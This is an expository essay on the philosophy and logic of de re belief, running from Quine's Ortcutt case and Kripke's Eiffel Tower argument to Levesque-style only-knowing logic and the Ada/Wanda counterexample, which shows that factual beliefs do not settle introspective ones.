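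A name is of an object for Ralph if the object played the right causal role in how he acquired the name. Kaplan compared names with pictures. A photograph of one identical twin is of her and not her sister, even though it looks equally like both, because she was the one in front of the camera. A name is vivid if Ralph associates enough images, memories and other descriptions with it to make its bearer a significant figure in his view of the world. "The shortest spy" meets neither condition. "The man in the brown hat" meets both, because Ortcutt caused the glimpses and Ralph has been thinking about him ever since.

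The causal condition explains why Ralph can have a belief about Ortcutt in particular but not about the shortest spy. The vividness condition is harder to defend. If a stranger steps on your foot in a dark cinema, you can surely believe of him that he is clumsy, even though you have almost no idea what he is like.

Chisholm required knowledge instead of a causal link. On his definition, S believes x to be F if there is a property C that only one thing can have at a time, S knows something that implies that x has C, and S believes that the thing with C is F. If George knows that the author of *Waverley* is Scottish, he believes Walter Scott to be Scottish, even if he doesn't know that Scott wrote the book. Chisholm thought this definition answered the spy objection, which in his version concerns the tallest spy. To know that the tallest spy is a spy, one would have to know that no two spies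 tie for tallest, and probably nobody knows that.

Chisholm's standard for knowledge is strict. He imagines a Washington correspondent who has slept for a week and wakes on 10 August 1974, still thinking that Nixon is President and that the President lives in California. The correspondent does not believe of Gerald Ford, the new President, that he lives in California. On Chisholm's account, this is because the correspondent no longer knows even that the President is a Republican, since his grounds for believing it equally support the falsehood that Nixon is President. The strict standard handles this case, but Kaplan's least spy is still a problem for it. People know that there are spies, and that no two people have the same time and place of birth, so they can know that there is a least spy. If they also believe that all spies are secretive, then by Chisholm's definition they believe of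 the least spy that he is secretive.

### Kripke's Eiffel Tower argument

Some philosophers accept exportation without restriction, a view Chisholm calls "latitudinarian". On this view, de re belief is just the special case of de dicto belief in which something actually fits the description. Ernest Sosa, who defended the view in 1970, gave an example in which a lieutenant tells his sergeant that the shortest man in the platoon should go first, not knowing that a new man, Shorty, has just joined. The sergeant tells Shorty, "The Lieutenant believes it is best that you go first", and this seems a perfectly good thing to say. Chisholm replied that Shorty could fairly object that the lieutenant doesn't know he exists. In his view, the sergeant should, strictly speaking, have said that the lieutenant's belief *implies* that Shorty should go first.

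Latitudinarians respond to the shortest spy case by accepting that Ralph believes someone to be a spy. They hold that saying so is misleading, because listeners will assume that he can help to catch somebody. Tomasz Zyglewicz, in a chapter of *Philosophical Approaches to Language and Communication* (Stalmaszczyk and Hinton, 2022), quotes a similar remark by Howard Burdick about a man who claims to know something about the oldest spy, but turns out to mean only that the oldest spy is a spy. Burdick calls the man a buffoon, but says it is not clear that he has misused the language.

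Saul Kripke's *Unrestricted Exportation and Some Morals for the Philosophy of Language* (2011) describes a case that doesn't fit this answer. The case involves Kim Philby, the British intelligence officer who spied for the Soviet Union, and p, which can be any false belief that Ralph holds.

1. p is false.
2. Ralph believes that p.
3. Ralph believes that Philby is a spy.
4. So Ralph believes that the thing that is Philby if p, and otherwise the Eiffel Tower, is a spy (from 2 and 3).
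5. The description in line 4 denotes the Eiffel Tower (from 1).
6. So Ralph believes of the Eiffel Tower that it is a spy (from 4 and 5, by exportation).

Everyone has some false beliefs, so the first two premises are easy to satisfy. Ralph does not need to have thought of the strange description, because Kripke counts him as believing line 4 if he would sincerely agree to it on reflection. Any other object Ralph can identify could replace the tower, and any other property he believes something has could replace being a spy. Kripke argues that any thinker who meets some minimal conditions can identify arbitrary material objects, numbers, and points in space and time. De re belief then becomes trivial, since nearly everyone believes of nearly everything that it is a spy, that it is blonde, and that it is clever. In Yablo's version (*Review of Philosophical Troubles*, 2013), FBI director J.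 Edgar Hoover turns out to believe of himself that he is a Russian spy.

Kripke comments that Ralph's belief in line 4 is really about Philby, because Philby is who Ralph thinks fits the description. Unrestricted exportation goes wrong because it depends only on who or what actually fits the description. Hintikka's condition gives the right answer here. Ralph believes p, so p is true in all his open worlds, and the description denotes Philby in all of them. The belief we may export is therefore about Philby.

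Tayebi (2019), in *Against Kripke on Unrestricted Exportation*, agrees that nobody could defend line 6 as true but misleading. He argues instead that the argument equivocates. Suppose that Ralph is at a party, looking at Philby, who has water in a martini glass, and mutters that the man drinking a martini is a spy. The only man with a martini is Jerry, whom Ralph has never noticed. Ralph doesn't believe that Jerry is a spy, and Tayebi thinks that nobody would blame exportation for the conclusion that he does. If "the man drinking a martini" means whoever is drinking one, then Ralph has no such belief to export. If it is Ralph's way of referring to Philby, then the exported belief is about Philby. Tayebi claims that the same is true of the description in line 4.

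This reply works better for the martini than for the Eiffel Tower. Ralph is certain that p and that Philby is a spy, and it follows that whatever fits Kripke's description is a spy. So he does seem to have the general belief as well. Tayebi answers that, if Ralph does have this belief, this is only another shortest-spy case. It sounds odder, according to Tayebi, because Ralph would then believe that either Philby or the Eiffel Tower is a spy, depending on p. But Ralph has no doubts about p, so from his point of view the description is just a long-winded way of picking out Philby. Zyglewicz also rejects the reply, and notes that Sosa felt the need to defend his theory against martini cases.

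Sosa did so by grouping together the descriptions a thinker takes to pick out the same thing. For Ralph at the party, "the man drinking a martini" is grouped with "the man in front of me", so in one sense his thought is about Philby. Sosa also kept the old sense, in which the thought is about Jerry. Zyglewicz proposes that only the sense based on groups should count for exportation. This blocks Kripke's conclusion because the contrived description is grouped with everything else Ralph thinks about Philby. The proposal does not require any special contact between Ralph and the object.

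According to Yablo, Kripke himself denies that anyone needs a rule for getting from de dicto to de re belief. People use the distinction without one, sometimes for serious purposes. For example, the police have a suspect when there is a particular person who they think may have done it, not merely when they think that someone did. Similarly, a machine does not compute a function if, when given x, it only returns the phrase "the value of the function at x". This is a good answer to anyone who thinks the distinction makes no sense, but it is less help with cases that people find unclear. In his review of *Philosophical Troubles*, the collection that contains Kripke's paper, Crimmins calls Kripke's optimism about ordinary usage wise, but adds that the distinctions people draw in talking about belief may or may not matter to the philosophy of mind.

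### Acquaintance, context and a stipulated name

Names introduced by stipulation are a useful test of all these views, because one can acquire such a name without learning anything about its bearer. Gareth Evans's example is "Julius", which he introduced as a name for whoever invented the zip. If Jill adopts the name, she can assert at once that Julius invented the zip. She also thinks that anyone who invents a fastener must be patient, so she believes that Julius was patient. If exactly one person invented the zip, then by the latitudinarian's standard she believes this of the actual inventor. She also does by Chisholm's stricter standard, provided she knows that exactly one person invented it. Most people would hesitate to agree, since Jill has only adopted a name.

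Theories of acquaintance explain the hesitation by holding that a belief can be about a thing only if the believer has some special link to it. In the oldest and strictest of these theories, Bertrand Russell held that we are acquainted with our own sense experiences, with general qualities and perhaps with ourselves, but not with other people. He took ordinary names such as "Bismarck" to be disguised descriptions, and thought even Bismarck's friends could think of him only as the cause of certain experiences. On this theory, Jill has no de re belief about Julius, but she has none about her mother either. The theory therefore cannot account for the difference between suspecting a particular person of being a spy and believing only that there are spies.

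In *The Varieties of Reference* (1982), Evans himself required that a thinker know *which* thing she is thinking about, meaning that she can tell it apart from everything else. She might do this by perceiving it, by being able to recognise it or by knowing facts that distinguish it. Jill knows a distinguishing fact, but Evans held that names like "Julius" are a special case. To understand one, a person needs only to grasp the condition that its bearer must meet, and she could think exactly the same thought if nobody had met it. Her thought is therefore not tied to the inventor as a thought about someone she could see would be. The best-known difficulty for Evans's requirement comes from Kripke's remark that many people know nothing about Richard Feynman except that he was a famous physicist. They can't tell him apart from other famous physicists, yet they seem able to believe that he was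 clever. Evans can say that they talk about Feynman by joining in other people's use of his name, without managing to think about him, but that is a surprising claim.

David Lewis's account in *Attitudes De Dicto and De Se* (1979) is more generous. On his view, a person believes x to be F if she is acquainted with x in some way and believes that the thing she is acquainted with in that way is F. She is acquainted with x if her states depend extensively on x's, through a causal connection of a kind suited to passing on information. Lewis includes famous dead people known only from history, so a person who has read about Pelé would qualify. Jill probably would not, because although she has seen many zips, and they exist because of what the inventor did, no information about the inventor's patience has reached her. The account's weakness is that causal dependence comes in degrees, so it is not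 obvious where acquaintance starts. For example, it is hard to say whether a historian who worked out the inventor's habits from surviving prototypes would be acquainted with the inventor.

The name "Julius" can meet one of Kaplan's two conditions without meeting the other. If Jill writes a novel about Julius, the name may become as vivid to her as any she has. It still won't be *of* the inventor, because she got the name from a stipulation and its vividness comes from her imagination. A tester who judged by how much Jill could say about Julius, and how confidently, would wrongly conclude that her name was *of* the inventor.

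Tyler Burge's *Belief De Re* (1977) draws the line differently. A belief is de dicto if concepts alone determine what it is about, and de re if the believer's situation has to supply the object. For example, when we see a man coming towards us through swirling fog, we can believe of him that he is wearing a red cap, though we may be unable to describe him well enough to single him out. The condition for being Julius, by contrast, already determines whom Jill's belief is about, so her belief is de dicto. Burge also argued that de re beliefs are more basic than de dicto ones, since someone who had only general concepts could not apply them to anything around her. In reply, a latitudinarian can follow Sosa in allowing descriptions from the thinker's own point of view, such as "the person I am looking at", which does single out the man in the fog. The situation would then have to supply only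 the thinker and perhaps the time, and the description would determine the object. Burge rejects this move, and the dispute depends on whether people who see something also have to think of it as the thing they are seeing, which small children presumably do not do.

### Is there one distinction here at all?

These theories all try to distinguish two kinds of belief. Daniel Dennett, in *Beyond Belief* (1982), doubted that there is such a distinction in psychology. A detective might start with the belief that whoever killed Smith was strong, then learn that the killer is left-handed, then where he lives, then his name, and finally meet him. At some point everyone will say that she has a belief about a particular man. Yet each step only adds to her information, and her state of mind need not change in kind at any point. Chisholm had similarly conceded that if we consider only our own beliefs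 as they seem to us, there is no obvious difference between de re and de dicto beliefs.

The way people report beliefs gives Dennett some support. In *Revisionist Reporting* (2020), Kyle Blumberg and Harvey Lederman describe Pete, who thinks any six-year-old can learn tennis in ten lessons but has never heard of Ann. If Jane and Jim both know that Ann is six, Jane can still tell Jim that Pete believes Ann can learn tennis in ten lessons. Her remark is useful because of what she and Jim know about Ann, and it reveals no link between Pete and Ann. If many de re reports are like this one, they are a poor guide to what goes on in the believer.

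The objection to Dennett is that the difference shows up in what people do. Quine's Witold may wish that his country had a president, or he may want a particular person to be president, and only in the second case will he campaign for someone. Dennett can answer that campaigning depends on further ordinary information, such as the name on the ballot paper and what the candidate looks like. This seems right, but it replaces one distinction with several abilities (naming, recognising, finding and describing), and a person can have some of these without the others. For Jill and the inventor of the zip, the only thing to find out is which of these abilities she has, and she has hardly any.

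Aloni formalises this variety in a logic. In her example, two cards lie face down in front of you, the ace of hearts and the ace of spades, and you know that the ace of hearts wins. Whether you count as knowing which card wins depends on why someone is asking. You do if they want to learn the rules, but not if they want to pick a card, because you can't tell whether the ace of hearts is on the left or the right. On her account, "which card" has no fixed meaning until the context settles how to identify cards.

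She represents a method of identification by a *conceptual cover*. A concept here is a function that picks out one individual in each possible world, as "the card on the left" does. A set of concepts C is a cover if, for every world w and every individual d, exactly one concept c in C has c(w) = d. Left and right form a cover, and so do hearts and spades. The set {left, spades} does not, because the card on the left might be the ace of spades, and then both concepts would pick out that card and neither would pick out the other. The context determines which cover variables range over. In the example, ∃x B(x = the winning card) is true with the cover {hearts, spades} but false with {left, right}, since the winning card is on the left in one open world and on the right in the other.

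Aloni's answer to Quine's question of whether Ralph believes Ortcutt to be a spy therefore depends on how the context identifies Ortcutt. The answer is yes if the context identifies him as the man in the brown hat, and no if it identifies him as the man at the beach. The two concepts cannot belong to the same cover because they pick out the same man in the actual world. This is why Ralph can believe Ortcutt to be a spy, and believe him not to be one, without contradicting himself. It also explains why the story is so puzzling, since the story makes both ways of identifying Ortcutt equally prominent and the reader has to choose between them. Jill's case works the same way. She knows who Julius is if the question is who invented what, but not if the question is which person in an old photograph he is.

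Because of this flexibility, the logic alone rules out very little. A cover can contain the concept "the shortest spy", in which case Ralph does believe someone to be a spy. Aloni relies on the conventions of conversation to exclude such covers, because a speaker who used one would give too little information. Kripke's case raises the same problem. One concept picks out Philby if p and otherwise the Eiffel Tower, and a second picks out the Eiffel Tower if p and otherwise Philby. In every world, each of the two things falls under exactly one of these concepts, so both concepts can belong to the same cover. With that cover, Ralph believes the Eiffel Tower to be a spy. Perhaps no real conversation would use it, but then conversational convention again has to exclude the absurd result. Kripke complained that his opponents used conversational convention as a "wastebasket" for awkward facts about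 usage.

### What each view would require of a tester

On the latitudinarian view, the tester need only ask factual questions until she is satisfied that the subject believes that α is F, and check for herself that exactly one thing is α. A subject that reliably answers that Pelé was a footballer then counts as believing it of Pelé. This result means very little if Kripke is right that the same standard gives the subject beliefs about almost everything. On Zyglewicz's version, the tester would also have to ask factual questions to find out which names and descriptions the subject takes to belong to the same thing, for instance whether Pelé and Edson Arantes do Nascimento are the same man. Chisholm's definition requires evidence of knowledge, so the tester would need to ask what the subject's grounds are and whether they would support falsehoods equally well.

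Behavioural tests can partly check whether a subject meets Evans's requirement. A tester could see whether the subject confuses facts about Pelé with facts about footballers who had similar careers. Correct answers would show that the subject has information that distinguishes Pelé, but not whether it is thinking about him or, as with Julius, about whoever fits that information.

On the theories of Kaplan, Lewis and Burge, the tester needs to know how the subject came by its belief. Imagine two readers who give the same answers to every question about Pelé. One learned the answers from newspaper reports that go back to people who saw him play. The other learned them from a novel whose author had never heard of him and, by coincidence, invented a footballer with the same name and career. Only the newspaper reader has beliefs about Pelé, but no list of answers could distinguish the two. On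 Russell's theory, knowing their sources would not help either, because no evidence could show that anyone has a de re belief about another person.

On Dennett's view, the tester should report what the subject can do with respect to Pelé rather than look for a single property: which questions it answers, under which names, and whether it can recognise him in a photograph. Aloni's view similarly but more precisely requires the tester to state the method of identification in advance, because "the subject knows who Pelé is" may be true when he is identified by name and false when he is identified by face.

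Hintikka's condition is itself hard to test. The tester has to establish ∃x B(x = c), and because the quantifier stands outside the belief, she can't simply ask the subject whether the sentence is true. She can ask "Who is c?", but the reply will be another name or description, d. The subject then believes that c is d, and the tester has to ask whether it knows who d is. The questions would end only if she reached a name whose bearer the subject could not be in doubt about.

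## What factual answers settle in first-order logic, and what they leave open

In Hector Levesque's logic of belief, every object has a special name, and nobody can be in doubt about which object it names. If the answer to "Who is c?" is one of these names, the tester has nothing more to ask. This removes the puzzles about Ortcutt and the shortest spy by stipulation, so we can return to the complete list without them and ask whether a tester who knew all of a subject's factual beliefs would know all its beliefs.

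Levesque (1987), in *All I Know*, extended earlier logics of belief to cover quantifiers and identity, and a longer paper, *All I know* (1990), followed. The logic is meant for knowledge bases, the collections of sentences that a computer system reasons from. Levesque and Lakemeyer (2022), in *The Logic of Knowledge Bases*, explain that people give such a system the information it needs and expect it to infer the rest, instead of programming it for specific tasks. Logicians still build on the framework. *Counterfactual Explanations as Plans* (2025) uses its names and worlds to reason about actions, and *Propositional Abduction via Only-Knowing* (2026) adds an operator for what an agent knows by abduction, or inferring an explanation.

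### Worlds, epistemic states and standard names

The language contains predicates such as "Spy", the identity sign, variables, the usual logical signs, the operator B and infinitely many standard names. We can picture the standard names as the numerals 1, 2, 3 and so on, each worn by a different person in an endless queue. A possible world determines, for every predicate and every number, whether the predicate is true of the person with that number. Spy(4) can be true in one world and false in another, but "4" denotes the same person in both. The subject's epistemic state, e, is the set of worlds compatible with its beliefs.

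Given e, these rules determine whether a sentence is true at a world w:

- Spy(n) is true if person n is a spy in w.
- m = n is true if m and n are the same numeral.
- ¬φ is true if φ is not, and φ ∧ ψ is true if both φ and ψ are.
- ∃x φ(x) is true if φ(n) is true for at least one numeral n.
- Bφ is true if φ is true at every world in e.

The rule for ∃ also applies when the variable is inside a belief, so ∃x B Spy(x) is true if and only if B Spy(n) is true for some standard name n. Quine's difficulty about Ortcutt does not arise, because each man has only one standard name. Hintikka's premise, ∃x B(x = 4), is true of every subject because 4 is 4 in every world. Exportation from a standard name is therefore always valid.

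Two standard names, however, can never denote the same object, so "Pelé" and "Edson Arantes do Nascimento" cannot both be standard names. A tester who used this logic would have to treat them more like descriptions, for instance with a predicate "is called Pelé", and a subject could then be unsure which number the predicate applies to. *Quantification In Autoepistemic Logic* (Konolige, 1991) uses the looser idea that having beliefs about an individual amounts to having a belief that uses a certain type of name for that individual. The theorist must then say which type, as Kaplan tried to do with vividness.

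When one B occurs inside another, the set e stays the same. B Spy(4) is therefore true at all the open worlds or at none of them, and the subject is always right about its own beliefs. The logic of B, known as K45, has three characteristic axioms, in which → means "if … then":

B(φ → ψ) → (Bφ → Bψ)

Bφ → BBφ

¬Bφ → B¬Bφ

The first, together with a rule that the subject believes every logical truth, makes the subject believe everything that follows from its beliefs, which no person does. Under the other two, called positive and negative introspection, the subject believes that it has the beliefs it has and that it lacks the ones it lacks. K45 does not require beliefs to be true. Pratt-Hartmann does, by assuming that the actual world is always open, but his results below also hold for false beliefs as long as at least one world is open.

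### Without quantifiers, the list settles everything

Suppose a language has no quantifiers and a tester has the complete list of a subject's factual beliefs. She wants to know whether the subject believes p ∨ Bq, where ∨ means "or" and Bq means that the subject believes q. She first checks whether q is on the list. If it is, Bq is true at every open world, so the subject believes the disjunction. If it isn't, Bq is false at every open world, so the subject believes the disjunction only if it believes p, which she can also check on the list.

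The same method works for longer sentences. The tester starts with an innermost B, replaces that B and the clause it applies to with "true" or "false", and works outwards until only a factual sentence is left. So in K45, two subjects with the same factual beliefs have all the same beliefs.

In *Stable Theories in Autoepistemic Logic* (1986), Marek credits this result to Robert Moore and shows how to construct the rest of the beliefs from the list. He calls a set of beliefs stable if it contains everything that follows from it, Bφ whenever it contains φ, and ¬Bφ whenever it does not contain φ. He also proves a converse, that any consistent list of factual sentences closed under logical consequence is the factual part of exactly one stable set. If a computer can check whether a factual sentence is on the list, it can check whether any given sentence is in the stable set.

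Even so, the list does not always determine which worlds are open. If there are infinitely many basic sentences and a subject has no opinions, every world is open. Removing one world changes no factual belief, because a factual sentence contains only finitely many basic sentences and some remaining world matches the missing one on all of them. By Moore's result, no other belief changes either. In a language with quantifiers, however, removing one world can change what the subject believes about its own beliefs.

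### Two subjects with the same factual beliefs

Schwering and Pagnucco (2019), in *A Representation Theorem for Reasoning in First-Order Multi-Agent Knowledge Bases*, give an everyday example of the kind of belief that causes the trouble. There are four cards, and two players hold one each. A player who can see only her own card knows that her opponent has one of the other three. She also knows that he is holding a card that she doesn't know he is holding:

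B∃x(Holds(x) ∧ ¬B Holds(x))

This has the same form as the sentence about unknown footballers, and Pratt-Hartmann's two agents differ over that sentence. Pratt-Hartmann refers to Levesque's 1990 paper for a sketch of part of the proof.

In his example, restated in terms of spies, exactly the odd-numbered people are spies in world w₀. For each i ≥ 1, the spies in world wᵢ are the odd-numbered people and number 2i, so in w₁ they are the odd-numbered people and number 2. No other predicate, apart from identity, is true of anyone in any of these worlds. Ada's beliefs leave open all of these worlds, and Wanda's leave open all of them except w₀.

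| World | Who is a spy | Open for Ada | Open for Wanda |
|---|---|---|---|
| w₀ | 1, 3, 5, 7, … | yes | no |
| w₁ | 1, 3, 5, 7, … and 2 | yes | yes |
| w₂ | 1, 3, 5, 7, … and 4 | yes | yes |
| w₃ | 1, 3, 5, 7, … and 6 | yes | yes |

Both women believe of every odd-numbered person that he or she is a spy, and neither believes this of any even-numbered person. Wanda is certain that there is one more spy among the even-numbered people. Ada thinks there may be one more or none.

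The easy half of the proof that Ada and Wanda have the same factual beliefs is showing that Wanda believes every factual sentence Ada believes. All of Wanda's open worlds are also open for Ada, so a sentence that is true in all of Ada's open worlds is true in all of Wanda's.

For the other direction, suppose that Wanda believes a factual sentence φ. Then φ is true in w₁, w₂, w₃ and so on, and we need to show that it is also true in w₀. Because φ is a finite string, it contains finitely many numerals. Suppose that the largest is 4. In w₃ the extra spy is number 6, whom φ does not mention. Now let everyone from 1 to 4 keep their number, and renumber the rest. Number 6 becomes 5, each odd number from 5 up increases by 2, and each even number from 8 up decreases by 2. Each number still belongs to exactly one person. The spies in w₃ were 1, 3, 5, 7, … and 6, and they now have exactly the odd numbers,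 as in w₀.

An exchange like this cannot affect whether φ is true. φ can refer to particular people only by numeral, and everyone whose numeral it contains has kept it. Anything else φ can express, such as that someone is a spy or that two spies are different people, depends on the pattern of spies and not on who has which number. So φ has the same truth value in w₃ and w₀. Since Wanda believes φ, it is true in w₃, and hence in w₀. If φ contains larger numerals, the same argument works using a world wᵢ with a larger i. Ada therefore believes φ, and the two women have exactly the same factual beliefs.

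They still disagree about this sentence:

∃x(Spy(x) ∧ ¬B Spy(x))

Each of them can take it to mean "there is a spy whom I do not believe to be a spy". In each of Wanda's open worlds, one even-numbered person is a spy, but she doesn't believe that person is a spy, because he or she is innocent in all her other open worlds. The sentence is therefore true at all her open worlds, and she believes it. One of Ada's open worlds is w₀, where every spy is odd-numbered and therefore someone she believes to be a spy. The sentence is false there, so Ada does not believe it.

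Exchanging the numbers cannot remove this difference, because it changes what a subject believes about individuals. Number 5 is a spy in all of Wanda's open worlds. Applying the exchange above to w₁ gives the number 5 to the old number 6, who is innocent there. Applying it to all of Wanda's worlds would therefore produce a different subject, who does not believe that number 5 is a spy.

If the actual world is w₅, everything that Ada and Wanda believe is true, so the example doesn't depend on either of them being mistaken. They would give the same answer to every factual question in the language, but a tester could distinguish them by asking the self-knowledge question "Are there any spies whom you don't believe to be spies?" Wanda would say yes, and Ada would say that she didn't know.

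### Why the language matters

Ada and Wanda in effect disagree about whether any even-numbered person is a spy. The tester cannot ask them that, because the language has no predicate for "even-numbered", and "2 is a spy, or 4 is a spy, or 6 is a spy, …" would be infinitely long. But for both Ada and Wanda, ¬B Spy(x) is true of exactly the even-numbered people. The belief operator therefore makes it possible to pick out a set of people that the factual part of the language cannot describe.

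Adding a predicate Even, true of the even-numbered people in every world, would help, because Wanda would then believe ∃x(Even(x) ∧ Spy(x)) and Ada would not. But the same construction works within the even numbers. Let the spies in the starting world be the multiples of four, and let each of the other worlds add one more spy from 2, 6, 10 and so on. Suppose one subject leaves all these worlds open and another rules out the starting world. As before, exchanging numbers shows that they have the same factual beliefs, provided that even numbers go only to people who already had one. The tester can add a predicate for "multiple of four", but she has to know in advance which set of people her two subjects have in mind.

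### Which beliefs the list leaves open

The counterexample does not affect simple de re beliefs. Whether there is someone whom the subject believes to be a spy, ∃x B Spy(x), depends only on whether B Spy(n) is true for some n, and the complete list settles this for each n. The list also settles "there are two different people whom the subject believes to be spies" and any other sentence in which no B occurs inside another B. This holds however many quantifiers outside the beliefs bind variables inside them, because one can replace all those variables with numerals.

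One B inside another is not always a problem either. Consider

∃x B(Spy(x) ∧ ¬B Tall(x))

which means that there is someone of whom the subject believes that he is a spy and that it does not believe him to be tall. Put a numeral in place of x, say 7. The inner part becomes B Tall(7), which has no variable left in it, and the tester can look up Tall(7) as she would in the language without quantifiers. For a sentence to escape the list, some quantifier must stand *between* two belief operators, inside the outer one, and bind a variable inside the inner one.

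Even this is not enough if the quantifier is "everyone", written ∀x. Suppose the tester wants to know whether the subject believes that it has identified every spy:

B∀x(Spy(x) → B Spy(x))

With standard names, believing that everyone is F is the same as believing of each person that he or she is F. One half of this equivalence is the Barcan formula, which *Multi-Agent Only-Knowing Revisited* proves for several agents. So the tester can go through the numerals one at a time. The subject believes that it has identified every spy if, for each n, it either believes that n is a spy or believes that n is not, and all of this is on the list. "Someone" is different because B∃x φ does not imply ∃x Bφ, as Belle, Lakemeyer and Levesque (2016) point out in *A First-Order Logic of Probability and Only Knowing in Unbounded Domains*. The list therefore always shows whether a subject believes that it has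 found all the spies, but not always whether it believes that it has missed one.

Wanda's belief also has no instances. She believes that someone is a spy without her believing it, but she cannot believe this of number 4 or anyone else. To believe "4 is a spy and I don't believe that 4 is a spy", she would have to believe that 4 is a spy. Because she is right about her own beliefs, she would then also believe that she believes it, which contradicts the second half. A tester who looked only for beliefs about particular people would miss the belief that distinguishes Wanda from Ada.

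Marek extends Moore's result to quantifiers by ruling out such beliefs. He requires that a subject believe someone is F only if it believes this of someone it can name. Under this condition and the matching one for "everyone", the factual beliefs that contain no quantifiers determine all the others. Marek calls the conditions very strong. They remove the difference between B∃x Spy(x) and ∃x B Spy(x). The card player does not meet them, and hardly anyone else does. It is a truth of logic that there is someone who is a spy if anyone is. (If there are spies, each of them is such a person, and if there are none, everyone is.) Marek's subject must believe every truth of logic, so it must believe of some particular person that he is a spy if anyone is. Ralph, who suspects nobody in particular, has no such belief.

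### Finite lists of questions

So far the tester has had the answers to infinitely many questions, but a real tester can ask only finitely many. One answer is enough to confirm ∃x B Spy(x), for instance that the subject believes number 7 to be a spy. It is harder to show that there is nobody whom the subject believes to be a spy. In an infinite domain, the tester can never show this by asking only whether particular people are spies, because there may be someone she has not yet asked about whom the subject believes to be a spy.

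General questions can help the tester. If the subject doesn't believe that there are spies, it cannot believe of anyone that he is one. Suppose instead that Ralph is sure that there are at least a thousand spies, but has no other opinion about who or how many they are. The tester asks about the first thousand people and finds that he does not believe any of them to be a spy. She then asks whether there are any spies apart from those thousand. Ralph doesn't know, because for all he believes, those thousand could be the only spies. If he believed anyone else to be a spy, he would have to believe that there was a spy outside the group. So a finite number of questions has shown that there is nobody whom Ralph believes to be a spy. Asking about 999 people would not have been enough, because he would have been certain of a spy outside the group anyway.

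The method fails when a subject believes that there are infinitely many spies, because it then believes that there are spies outside every finite group. No finite set of factual answers can show that such a subject has no de re belief of this kind. To see why, choose a person n whom none of the questions mentions. For each tested sentence that the subject doesn't believe, take an open world where the sentence is false. (If it believes them all, take any open world.) That world contains infinitely many spies, so the questions don't mention at least one of them. Let this spy and n exchange places, unless they are the same person. The tester's sentences all keep their truth values, and n is a spy in the resulting world. A second subject who leaves open only the worlds produced in this way believes exactly the same tested sentences as the first, and it believes of n that he is a spy.

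### Three people instead of infinitely many

If the domain is finite and every member has a standard name, a complete list of factual beliefs determines everything again. Let the only people be Ann, Boris and Carol, with the standard names a, b and c. "Someone is a spy" then means the same as "Ann is a spy, or Boris is, or Carol is", and the tester can rewrite the troublesome sentence without a quantifier:

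B[(Spy(a) ∧ ¬B Spy(a)) ∨ (Spy(b) ∧ ¬B Spy(b)) ∨ (Spy(c) ∧ ¬B Spy(c))]

Suppose that the subject believes Ann to be a spy but does not believe this of Boris or Carol. Then B Spy(a) is true, while B Spy(b) and B Spy(c) are false. The part about Ann drops out and the sentence reduces to

B(Spy(b) ∨ Spy(c))

The tester can ask the factual question "Is either Boris or Carol a spy?" to find out whether the subject believes there is a spy it has not identified.

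A small version of the Ada and Wanda case confirms this. Both are sure that Ann is a spy. Ada leaves open three possibilities: Ann is the only spy, Boris is the only other spy, or Carol is the only other spy. Wanda rules out the first, so she believes that Boris or Carol is a spy. Ada does not believe this, so their factual beliefs differ. With infinitely many people, the sentence that distinguishes them would be infinitely long.

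This always works because there are finitely many worlds. With three people and one predicate there are 2³ = 8 worlds, and so 2⁸ = 256 sets of worlds. For each set, we can write a factual sentence that is true in exactly those worlds, so different epistemic states always come with different factual beliefs. The card player's belief is not a counterexample, because there are only four cards. A counterexample requires infinitely many objects, or at least a subject whose beliefs do not limit the objects to a known finite set.

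### Asking how sure the subject is

A tester who asked for degrees of belief instead of yes-or-no answers could also distinguish Ada from Wanda. Suppose Wanda gives w₁ a probability of 1/2, w₂ 1/4, w₃ 1/8 and so on, while Ada gives w₀ 1/2, w₁ 1/4, w₂ 1/8 and so on. There is never more than one even-numbered spy, so the probability that there is one is the sum of the probabilities that number 2 is a spy, that number 4 is, and so on. The sum is 1 for Wanda and 1/2 for Ada.

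In general, if a subject has a single probability distribution over worlds, and the probability that one of an infinite series of mutually exclusive cases holds is always the sum of their probabilities, then its probabilities for factual sentences determine the whole distribution. If believing something means giving it a probability of 1, these probabilities also determine all its beliefs about its beliefs. The tester still needs infinitely many answers. After any finite number, the remaining probability could belong to even-numbered people the tester has not asked about, or to the possibility that there are no more spies.

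However, a subject may not have exact probabilities. In the logic of Belle and colleagues, an epistemic state is a set of distributions, and the subject believes φ with probability r only if every distribution in the set gives φ that probability. This suits a subject who knows only that there is a spy, because the subject need not believe that any particular person's probability of being a spy is zero, or that it is above zero. But two subjects can still agree about every factual sentence, probabilities included, and disagree about whether there is a spy they have not identified. Suppose Wanda's set contains one distribution that is certain of w₁, one that is certain of w₂, and so on, and Ada's contains all of these and one that is certain of w₀.

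### When one sentence states everything the subject knows

Pratt-Hartmann mainly studies a different way of closing the gap. An agent that learns one proposition at a time has learned only finitely many at any point, so their conjunction states everything it knows. He defines an operator TK, for "total knowledge". TKφ is true if the subject knows φ and knows no factual sentence that does not follow from knowing φ. If φ is itself factual, the list of factual beliefs then consists of φ and its logical consequences.

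The definition restricts only what the subject knows about the facts. Pratt-Hartmann proves that two subjects with the same total knowledge still can't differ about their own beliefs, although one would expect after Ada and Wanda that they could. If φ is a subject's total knowledge, φ determines whether the subject knows any other sentence, including sentences about what it knows.

The proof relies on the fact that a finite sentence can name only finitely many of infinitely many people. Suppose that φ is factual and contains no numerals except 1 and 3. The subject believes that number 50 is a spy only if φ implies it. Since φ mentions neither 50 nor 60, swapping these numbers leaves φ unchanged, so φ implies that 50 is a spy if and only if it implies that 60 is. The same is true of any two people whom φ does not mention, so the subject either believes each of them to be a spy or believes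 this of none of them. In general, the subject believes either finitely many things to be F or all but finitely many.

This makes it possible to translate beliefs about beliefs into factual ones. Let φ be "1 and 3 are spies, and there are at least three spies". The only people whom the subject believes to be spies are 1 and 3, so B Spy(x) is equivalent to x = 1 ∨ x = 3, and the tester can replace one with the other:

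B∃x(Spy(x) ∧ ¬B Spy(x))

B∃x(Spy(x) ∧ x ≠ 1 ∧ x ≠ 3)

The second sentence reports the factual belief that there is a spy other than 1 and 3, which φ implies. If φ had been only "1 and 3 are spies", it would not have implied this, and the subject would not have believed that it had missed anyone. Pratt-Hartmann applies such replacements one after another to remove every inner K from a sentence.

Ada and Wanda believe that the odd-numbered people are spies. There are infinitely many odd-numbered people and infinitely many others, so no single sentence can state everything that either woman knows. Pratt-Hartmann proves that the same is true of every subject who believes infinitely many things to be F and fails to believe it of infinitely many others. The assumption that total knowledge fits into one sentence therefore rules out such subjects when the language has quantifiers, although without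 quantifiers it rules out no consistent description of what a subject does and does not know.

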